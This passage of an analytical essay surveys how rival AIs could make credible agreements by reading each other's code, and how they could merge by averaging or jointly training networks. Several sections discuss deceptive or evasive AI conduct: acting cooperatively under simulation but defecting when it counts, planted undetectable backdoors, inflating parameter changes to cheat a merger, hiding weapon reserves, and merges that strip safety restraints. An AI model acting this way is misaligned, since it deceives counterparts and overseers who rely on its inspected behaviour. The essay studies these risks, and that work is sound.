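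Desai and colleagues warn that the losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path to estimate how that party would rate its prospects. On the lake where moves always worked, the party that wanted goal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned towards goal 1, when its estimate fell sharply. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, likewise write that such contracts bring benefits only if the parties still honour them after the bets are settled.

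In Dai's merger, the founders hand over everything, so the loser cannot rebel unless it has hidden a reserve. Rebellion is a greater danger if the founders survive or if human owners still back them. For example, two countries might agree to share an AI on these terms. After a few years of good forecasts by one side, the other would find that the AI it had helped to build was working almost entirely for its rival. The losing country would still have its own government, engineers and power stations, and a strong reason to use them to rebel.

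## Programs that read each other's code before they act

Contracts between human rivals usually depend on a court or another outside power to punish whoever breaks them. Two AIs at the end of a war may have no such power to rely on, but if each can read the program that will decide the other's next move, their promises might be credible anyway.

Suppose each AI has to decide, once and at the same moment, whether to destroy its weapons. Game theorists call this kind of choice a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Destroying the weapons counts as cooperating and keeping them as defecting. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

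| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

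Now suppose each AI submits a program to make the choice, and each program receives the other's full text before it acts. A's choice of program can then change what B's program does. If B's program cooperates only when the text of A's program shows that it will cooperate, A can't get 5 by defecting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither AI could get more by changing only its own program. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a game theorist, says that researchers first described this setting in about 1984 and then reinvented it roughly three times.

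### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that sustains cooperation takes one line. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), both players submit a program that compares the two programs' texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 3. If player A submits a different program, player B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching.

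The weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. An extra space has the same effect. Oesterheld gives the example of one programmer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs mean the same thing, but both would defect, and each programmer would get 1.

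This matters less for two AIs that can negotiate, because they can agree on the text beforehand. It would matter more if they had to maintain the arrangement for years, since any update by either side would break it.

A program that checks its opponent's code for a password instead of an exact match can cooperate with more opponents, but it is easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalls an early programming tournament in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

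### Searching for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a program that tests what the other program will do rather than how its text looks, so spaces and comments no longer matter. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, the program can't end up with 0, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

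When two copies of the program meet, they cooperate. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that neither could find a proof and both would defect. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that both find a proof despite this circularity.

In plain words, the theorem concerns statements for which one can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true". Löb showed that any such statement can itself be proved. This is not as obvious as it sounds, because a proof system can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. For the two programs, the argument runs as follows:

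1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the programs, so it can be proved without knowing whether a proof of the statement exists.
4. By Löb's theorem, a proof of the statement does exist.
5. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Real programs can't search for a proof forever. Critch proved a version of the theorem for searches that stop at a fixed proof length. Two programs that search this way still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

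A program can choose wrongly if its limit on proof length is too low. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short, and it gets a payoff of 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. Critch and colleagues call the program of Bárász and colleagues DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If DUPOC's search ends too early, it defects against a partner that would have cooperated.

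The search could also take far too long. To keep their argument simple, Critch and colleagues have the programs try every possible string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, too many for any computer to check. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for more efficient searches too.

A cleverer search can't help if every proof is too long. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The program looks for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and cooperates if it finds none. To cooperate with this program, DUPOC would have to prove that the program's search fails, which may take more steps than the search was allowed. Whether such a proof would fit within DUPOC's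 limit depends on an open problem in logic. A partner that cooperates by default may therefore be harder to trust than one that cooperates for a provable reason.

### Running the other program

A program could avoid proofs by simulating its opponent and copying what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent does in the simulation.

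Suppose each program has a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain of simulations. When two copies meet, the chain contains 20 programs on average and more than 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate and get 3.

A program that always defects does much worse than one that always cooperates, which gets 3. Oesterheld's program cooperates with the defector 5% of the time and otherwise copies its defection, so the defector gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average. Occasional defection also lowers the average payoff, to about 2.96 for a program that cooperates 95% of the time.

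Lowering the probability reduces what a constant defector gets but lengthens the chain of simulations. At 0.01, the defector gets only 1.04, and the chain contains 100 programs on average.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The simulation takes the place of the earlier round, so the program can respond to its opponent's behaviour even though the game is played only once.

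Two sides might choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether such programs are compatible. Löb's theorem suggests that DUPOC and the simulating program are. If there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates with DUPOC, DUPOC would cooperate. The simulating program would then cooperate too, either immediately or by copying DUPOC. So if there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it would cooperate, which is the condition Löb's theorem requires.

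### Stable outcomes that are bad

Reading code makes mutual cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than defect as well, so two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium.

Unequal deals can also be stable. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. In this game, each player can secure 1. Suppose A always cooperates, B cooperates 60% of the time, and each program defects if the other's code differs from the agreed text. A gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and B gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. A has no reason to change its program, because it would then get at most 1. Code inspection can enforce a deal like this, but the AIs still have to bargain over which deal to enforce.

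*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that programs that simulate each other can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's result unless they have access to the same random numbers.

A program that cooperates by default can do worse than one that defects by default. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. But when two copies of CUPOD meet, each finds such a proof, by the same argument from Löb's theorem. They both defect and get 1 each, whereas two copies of DUPOC, which defects by default, get 3 each. The argument works the same way for cooperation and defection, so a program that searches for a proof of either can end up making it true.

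Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, and Duclaux and colleagues answered this for the proof system they specified. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it a payoff of 5 and leaves CUPOD with 0.

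Duclaux and colleagues also calculated the equilibria for a set of eight programs, with slightly different payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and −1 for the other player). The equilibria fell into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. In the third, they randomise among programs, and both cooperate 11 times in 18.

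They then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. This result is encouraging, but it depends on a small set of programs and an assumption about two matches whose outcomes are unproven. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation.

### Language models as readers and writers

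People wrote or designed all the programs described so far. To use this method themselves, AIs would have to read an unfamiliar strategy and write a good one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested both abilities in large language models.

The reading test used 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model was given a program's code and had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It scored 88.0% when the class names, which might have given the strategy away, were replaced, and 84.2% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. The model was therefore relying mostly on the code's logic rather than on familiar names. Programs that use chance were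 harder to predict, which is a problem for Oesterheld's solution. The best models are now well ahead of those tested and would probably score higher.

Imperfect reading can still support cooperation. Suppose each of two AIs judges the other's program correctly 88% of the time, makes its errors independently, and cooperates if it judges the other cooperative. With the payoffs in the table above, two honest AIs would get about 2.87 each. A plain defector would fool its partner 12% of the time and get only 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. To do better than an honest AI, a cheat would need to fool its partner about 47% of the time. The benchmark doesn't show how hard that is, because its programs weren't written to mislead anyone.

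The writing experiment came closer to this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write Python programs to play against each other. They told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. A program could read its current opponent's code while running. Between stages, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, both in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

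The models allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote misleading code with any frequency. They still didn't score much higher than their opponents. The models told to avoid exploitation mostly wrote defences and lost only moderately to the others.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which type would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only the cooperative type was stable, but so was a population of only the deceptive type. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over.

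The experiment is weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time, and most turned into versions of tit for tat, which works because the players meet again and doesn't require reading code. The experiment shows that a language model can write programs that respond to another program's strategy, but not that such programs would cooperate in a single round with everything at stake.

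Language models have also begun to write proofs about such programs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and the strategies are only a few lines long. Still, no one has to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, which would be useful between enemies.

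### When the program is a trained network

Rival AIs would probably be trained neural networks, whose weights are easy to read but hard to understand. This difficulty affects the three methods to different degrees.

Exact matching still works for networks. Two AIs can compare fingerprints of their files, which are short codes that change if any part of a file changes. The fingerprint would have to cover everything that affects behaviour, including each AI's instructions, memory and tools, because the same network can act differently under different instructions. This method helps only copies, because rivals from separate developers would have different weights.

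Programs that rely on proofs face the most difficulty, because Cooper and colleagues share Marcellino's doubt that anyone could prove much about a large neural network. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs that fall short of certainty, and Oesterheld agrees. But neither knows whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

Simulation seems the most practical, because it needs only the weights and enough computing power. But the network might be able to tell a simulation from the real decision, and could then cooperate when tested and defect when its choice counted. In Oesterheld's model this can't happen, because a simulated program receives the same input as a real one. To meet that condition, a simulation of an AI deciding whether to give up its weapons would have to reproduce everything the AI could see at that moment, including the state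 of the weapons.

The AIs could also keep the networks out of the decision. Each could give control of its weapons to a short, ordinary program that the other side could read and prove things about. The networks would write and check these programs, much as Kimi-K2 did, but couldn't overrule them. Neither side would then need to understand the other's network, but each would have to be sure that the other's program controlled all of its weapons.

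Duclaux and colleagues model cases in which each side learns only part of what the other's program will do. A program receives a probability for each possible opponent, and cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is high enough. When programs required 80% confidence and the information came from the opponent's behaviour, full cooperation became stable once the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When they required 50% confidence, removing 14% was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency. These thresholds come from the same eight known programs, but an AI could face an opponent unlike any it had considered.

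They also prove a more general result: if each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other side observes, reading code adds nothing, and the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this holds even if only one player has this ability. That player will defect, because the other side can't respond to a change it can't see, and the other side will defect in turn.

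Trained networks may allow this kind of hidden change. Theoretical work in cryptography has shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains some kinds of network can plant a hidden behaviour that no practical inspection will find.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, can make hidden behaviour easier to detect. Researchers can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, change those patterns to see how the output changes, and sometimes partly trace how the network reached a particular answer. An AI inspecting a rival might find signs of a plan to deceive it. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, because current methods explain only part of what a large network does. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability to help AIs reason about one another, but they leave the step from their small programs to large networks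 to future work.

### Showing which program is running

Even a complete understanding of a program is useless if a different one makes the decision. Program equilibrium assumes that the program being read is the one that decides. In Tennenholtz's version, the players submit their programs to a shared computer, which runs both. The AIs may not need a court, but they need a computer that neither side has tampered with and a way to ensure that the chosen actions are carried out.

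Two AIs that keep their own computers can partly check what program the other is running in several ways. A secure chip can sign a report of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that its owner can't read. The other side then has to trust the chip's maker and trust that nobody has extracted the key. An AI could instead publish a fingerprint of its program and attach to each decision a cryptographic proof that this program produced it. Such proofs don't depend on a trusted chip, but for a large neural network, producing one takes far more computing than making the decision. The other side could use less computing by rerunning a random sample of past decisions and comparing the results, though this would not catch an AI that planned to cheat only once.

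All these methods apply only to decisions that an AI discloses. Like the joint construction of a successor, they can't rule out a hidden reserve, such as a second program that controls undeclared weapons.

### How organisms manage without reading genomes

Organisms can't inspect a partner's genome before they cooperate, but some check for something like a password. A "green-beard gene" gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. Like the tournament entries that looked for particular words, a green-beard gene is open to cheating, because a mutant that keeps the mark but stops helping receives help without giving any. A mark is evidence of how a partner will behave only while it is hard to fake or tied to the behaviour.

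Many organisms respond to what a partner has already done. Soybeans house nitrogen-fixing bacteria in small swellings on their roots. If the bacteria in one swelling supply little nitrogen, the plant seems to reduce the oxygen that reaches them, and they multiply less. This response doesn't require any information about the bacteria's genes. But this kind of sanction works only if the partners stay together long enough for it to matter.

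Shared reproduction aligns most of a mitochondrion's interests with its host's, so there is less need for signals and sanctions. Where it works, neither partner has to predict what the other will do.

Rival AIs could copy the soybean by disarming in small steps, each stopping as soon as the other fell behind. This would work until one of them was too weak to punish the other. The last steps would again be a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Past behaviour would be a poor guide to whether an AI would cheat then, because one that planned to would have behaved well up to that point.

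## Merging trained neural networks

Every formula for combining goals starts with two utility functions, but a trained neural network has no utility function written in its code. The forum question *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* objects that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, the claim that they could merge them is not much better than the same claim about humans.

One of Dai's two replies to this objection is that the AIs don't need to write their goals down. Each could find the parts of its network that rate outcomes, and they could then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two ratings. To agree on the weights, they would probably still have to understand those parts well enough to put both ratings on a common scale.

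A trained network's goal might be too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate. Dai doubts that this would matter for long, because other AIs with separable goals could be nearly as intelligent. Those AIs could merge, coordinate better and outcompete the rest. He also expects AIs that keep improving themselves to end up with explicit goals, which would be harder for others to manipulate and less likely to drift.

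Dai's other reply is that a merger doesn't require utility functions. Two AIs could negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise. This is somewhat like two people raising a child, though human parents usually hand over their resources as late as possible. He adds that both routes would be easier for AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips. That would be bad for humans, whose values are complicated.

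The argument from competition assumes that an AI can have a separable goal without losing much ability, which nobody has shown. But networks that only rate outcomes already exist. Developers train many language models with a reward model, a second network that reads an answer and gives it a score. Two reward models can easily be combined by averaging their scores. However, a reward model is separate from the model it trains, which may have learned something other than the goal the scores were meant to teach.

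### Averaging two networks

Engineers already combine trained models more directly, by averaging the models themselves. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of all the parameters in two networks, weight merging produces a third network with the parameters

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is the first network's share. The averaging takes no training, and the merged network costs no more to run than either parent.

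The merger works only if each position in the list of weights does the same job in both networks. A small network with one input x and two hidden units shows why. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight, replaces a negative result with 0 (rectifying), and multiplies the result by its output weight. The network then adds the two products.

| | Input weights | Output weights | Output if x = 3 | Output if x = −3 |
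|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 | −3 |
| Network 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Their average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both networks compute x with the same two units, but in the opposite order. Averaging them equally (λ = 0.5) cancels every weight. At other values of λ, the merged network computes (2λ − 1)²·x, so at λ = 0.75 it returns a quarter of the correct output. The error is largest at equal shares, the split that two evenly matched parties would want.

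A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and layers in real networks have far more units, so two networks trained separately will almost never have their units in the same order by chance. Copies of one trained network start with the same order, and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) usually changes them too little to disrupt it. This is why weight merging usually requires networks with a common ancestor.

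Engineers can sometimes merge separately trained networks by reordering their units first. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, introduced three algorithms that rearrange one network's units to match the other's without changing what it computes. They merged two image-recognition networks trained separately on the same set of small pictures, and found no rise in error anywhere on the straight line between their weights. They also found a counterexample, so reordering doesn't always work. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) identifies a weakness in the version for more than two networks, which matches each network to the average of the others. The average of unmatched networks may be a useless guide. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, so that eight networks become one in three stages.

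Reordering still requires two networks of the same design, and rival AIs from different developers would probably differ in size and structure. It would work better for two AIs derived from the same publicly released model. These AIs would be more like the relatives in a fraternal transition than like unrelated partners.

### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing combined goals in *Rewarded soups*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of one trained model for each of several rewards, averaged the copies and scored the average on all the rewards. They tried this method on several kinds of model.

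One test used LLaMA-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, to summarise news articles. One copy was trained with a reward model that favoured complete summaries, and another with one that favoured factual accuracy. Models made by averaging the two copies scored better than the straight line between their parents' scores, so each gain in one reward came with a smaller loss in the other than if averaging had simply blended those scores.

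Rame and colleagues then compared averaging with joint training, in which a single model learns from a weighted sum of the rewards. They measured the area between each method's best results and an ideal point, so a smaller figure is better:

| Task | Averaged models | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Captioning images | 0.140 | 0.140 |

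The two methods performed about equally well, but averaging needed only two training runs to cover every trade-off between two rewards, while joint training needed a new run for each one. In the captioning test, setting λ equal to the weight a user placed on each reward also gave close to the best result, so a share of the parameters worked much like a weight in a weighted sum of goals.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. Averaging beat joint training for an image generator, but joint training did slightly better for a simulated humanoid, where one reward favoured speed alone and the other also penalised forceful movements. Another model had to find objects in pictures, with separate rewards for small, medium and large ones. An equal average of the three copies did about as well on each objective as the model had before this training, and joint training did no better.

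Two AIs building a successor would find it useful to try many values of λ before choosing one. But most of these rewards were fairly similar. In several of the language tests, both reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their makers had built and trained them, so they disagreed much less than a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would.

### When the objectives conflict

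Later experiments have tried harder cases. *LEMUR* (2026) describes one with a simulated running robot and two artificial teachers. Two measures defined the robot's performance. Teacher A gave them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and teacher B gave them 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers trained one network for each teacher, both from the same initial parameters, and averaged them:

| B's share of the average | Score by A's standard | Score by B's standard |
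|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Both scores fall towards the middle and recover on the far side, as in the two-unit example. The averaged robot seems to have become bad at running, because a trade between the two teachers' wishes would have raised one score as the other fell. The networks shared a starting point but apparently learned their skills separately from there, whereas the copies in *Rewarded soups* began as an already competent model.

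Joint training did much better on the same robot. Its best single compromise scored 4,886 on a measure that gives two-thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher. The equal average would score about 605 on the same measure. The comparison is loose, because the 4,886 comes from the best runs during training and the 605 from average test runs, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

Merging can also fail when language models share a common ancestor. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, fine-tuned one copy of a small language model on mathematics and another on programming. As the programming copy's share of the merged model rose, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no mixture matched both specialists. In another test, one copy learned to reason at length before answering and the other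 to answer immediately. The merged model was supposed to do either on request, but its answers were long or short depending on which parent had the larger share, whatever the request.

Choosing each model's share of the mixture carefully reduces the damage. When Kim and colleagues searched for the best mixture of three specialists, plain averaging kept 83.1% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 84.4% for the mathematics specialist. Their own remedy was to train each copy on some of the other's material before merging, for example 70% its own and 30% the other's. These copies merged well over a wide range of shares. Two AIs could do the same, but each would have to train a version of itself partly on its rival's goal, so the two versions would already have begun to converge before they were averaged.

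When a language model's rewards conflict, neither averaging nor joint training is consistently better. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) compares them on a scale from 0 to 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two of an assistant's objectives, averaging scored 0.68 and joint training 0.83. With the same weights on two objectives for summaries, they scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively. The joint-training figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) proposes a newer form of joint training and reports better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than with averaging.

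Larger models seem to merge better. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest error a merged model could reach fell as the underlying model grew. Most of the benefit came from the first few specialist models, and further gains shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number merged. This is encouraging for mergers of advanced AIs, but the study measured how well models predict text from different subject areas. A model can know both chemistry and law without compromising on either, whereas two goals that require the same resources can't both be fully achieved.

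### Whether safety training survives

Safety training is a useful test because it often teaches a model not to do certain things, and the founders of a successor would want some of their own restraints to survive the merger. For example, one founder might insist that the successor never attack a third party.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two copies of a one-billion-parameter model that had different safety skills. They had trained one copy to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse harmful requests even when disguised. When the two copies contributed equally, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, close to the 88% refused by the copy trained for that task. But accuracy at grading harm fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, which is worse than guessing.

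The parameter changes for the two skills barely opposed each other. The grading skill seems to have been lost mainly because the changes from refusal training were four to five times as large, so weighting the two equally gave refusal much more influence. Weighted sums of goals have a similar problem when the two utility functions are on different scales. Choudhary and colleagues also retrained the refusal copy on a smaller set of examples, to match the size of the grading copy's set. Three of the four merging methods still lost the grading skill. The fourth recovered some of it, reaching 20%, but the merged model then refused only 29% of the disguised requests.

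One of the methods, TIES, handles parameters that the two parents changed in opposite directions. It picks the direction with the greater total change and drops the changes that go the other way. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this particularly valuable for models trained on conflicting values, because it preserves the dominant signal in each parameter. In Choudhary's experiment, TIES kept the refusal model's direction in 73.5% of these conflicts, and accuracy at grading fell to 0.6%. For two founders who want a compromise, this is closer to absorption, because only one direction survives in each disputed parameter.

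Merging can also remove a dangerous behaviour, though not always the most important one. Some models trained on one kind of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged models of this kind by averaging only their adapters, small sets of extra parameters that fine-tuning adds while the main network stays fixed.

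When both parents were broadly misaligned, one from medical and the other from financial training, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment. When the other parent was harmless, an equal mixture kept about 1%. But the narrow behaviour learned in training faded more slowly as the harmless parent's share grew. In one model, with that share at 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. Someone testing such a model with general questions could find almost nothing wrong and miss the bad medical advice. These results fit with earlier work that Choudhary and colleagues cite, in which one misaligned model made a merger with aligned ones less safe.

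The exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that both its appearance and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the training data, such as answer length. They also found that changes inside the adapters, which others had proposed as a sign of misalignment, didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. That is a problem for Dai's first reply. Earlier researchers had traced this misalignment to a single direction in the network's activity, which they could add or remove, and Dai had in mind isolated parts of this sort.

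Merging can also weaken a model's restraints while leaving its abilities largely intact. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers merged two safety-trained models back towards their own untuned ancestors. Scores on a test of toxic writing dropped towards the ancestors' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), a carelessly merged model sometimes begins with a refusal and then supplies part of the harmful procedure. The paper proposes limiting how far the merged model can move from the safety-trained parent. In a merger between rivals, this would protect one founder's restraints by reducing the other's influence.

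### Test scores and lasting goals

Engineers chose which of these models to merge, tried different shares for each parent and kept the results they liked. Two AIs would instead have to agree on the shares, and each would prefer a larger one for itself. Most of the successful mergers also involved parents with a common origin, and no parent tried to cheat.

An AI could cheat by exploiting the imbalance that Choudhary and colleagues found. If, before the merger, it enlarged the parameter changes that encode its goal, an agreed half share would give it more than half the influence. Its rival could measure the changes and scale them down, but changes of the same size can still have different effects.

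A larger limitation is that the researchers tested the merged models' behaviour, which may not reveal their goals. A model that writes complete and accurate summaries may have no goal that it would keep pursuing in a new situation or protect from retraining. The founders of a successor would need it to keep to the compromise for years, even after it had more power than either of them. No experiment with averaged models has tested whether they would do this. The results on emergent misalignment are a reason for caution, because they show that merging can change a model's behaviour much more outside its training than within it.

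### Joint training and distillation

Joint training takes longer than averaging but can produce abilities that averaging can't. Zhou and Rodolà also studied models that answer questions about what is happening inside another model. One had trained on two tasks together, and two others had trained on one task each. The researchers tested all three on a task none had trained on, finding a secret word that a target model was hiding. The jointly trained model succeeded 23.7% of the time. The single-task models succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and mergers of the two at most 12.6%. Most of the changes that joint training made to the parameters could not be reproduced by any weighted average of the single-task models.

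Dai's first reply would also amount to joint training in practice, because the successor would learn from a weighted average of two networks' ratings. It would learn under the combined goal from the start, so the founders wouldn't need similar networks or a common ancestor. But they would need to extract ratings that accurately reflected each founder's goals, even in situations neither had encountered.

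Even with good ratings, training on a weighted sum of objectives can go badly. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a persistent failure in which some objectives improve and others get worse. Roughly, an objective declines during training if the answers that score well on the weighted sum tend to score badly on that objective. The paper proposes raising an objective's weight when it begins to fall behind. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, likewise found that simple weighting could make training unstable, and adjusted each training step to reduce the conflict between objectives. Founders could bargain over such corrections too, since one that had agreed to a fixed weight might object when the training procedure raised the other's.

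The founders could avoid retraining for every change of weights by training models at a few settings and averaging the nearest two. To get a weight of 0.3 from models trained at 0.2 and 0.6, they would give the 0.6 model a share of (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2), or one quarter. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) uses this method but notes that nothing guarantees the result will behave like a model trained at 0.3.

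Distillation, another slow route, trains a new model on the outputs of older "teacher" models. The teachers can have different designs and never have to reveal their parameters, which would suit rivals that want to keep their code private. Distillation becomes harder when the teachers disagree. *Self-OPD* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, explains that one common method sends each request to the teacher whose objective it matches. The new model then performs well on each teacher's objective only for that teacher's kind of request. If two AIs merged this way, their successor would pursue one goal in some tasks and the other goal in the rest, without combining them, and the method would not settle how to use a resource that both AIs wanted.

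The paper's own method has the model produce several outputs, scores each one on all the objectives together and trains the model towards the one with the highest score. This is closer to a real compromise, but it again requires a way to score each founder's goal. Distillation from behaviour alone doesn't require this, but it copies only the behaviour the teachers display. A founder that acted more cooperatively than it was would pass on that cooperative behaviour instead of its goal. The deception would work against the founder, unless it had also hidden something in its examples, such as an unusual response to a rare request.

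## A settlement after a war, worked with numbers

Two AIs that could verify each other's promises and merge easily would have had good reason to do so before they fought, so a war between two AIs is evidence that merging was hard for them. Suppose that merging is easy for half of all pairs of AIs, and that 10% of those pairs go to war, compared with 50% of the pairs for which merging is hard. Out of 100 pairs, 5 of the easy pairs and 25 of the hard pairs would fight. The chance that merging is easy for a pair that has fought is therefore 5 in 30, or one in six.

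These figures are invented, but the conclusion depends only on the assumption that easy merging makes war less likely. The war is weaker evidence that merging is hard if human owners started it, or if the AIs learned to verify agreements only while fighting. The type of obstacle also matters, because fighting removes some obstacles and leaves others in place.

### Why rational enemies fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war wastes resources both sides could have kept. In his example, two parties can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon asks why rational parties would fail to agree on such a split.

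The two sides may have private information about their own strength, which can leave both too confident of winning to accept any split. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither believes the other. Revealing the truth can also weaken the side that reveals it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians held Japan's army in contempt. Japan couldn't correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

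They may also be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate later.

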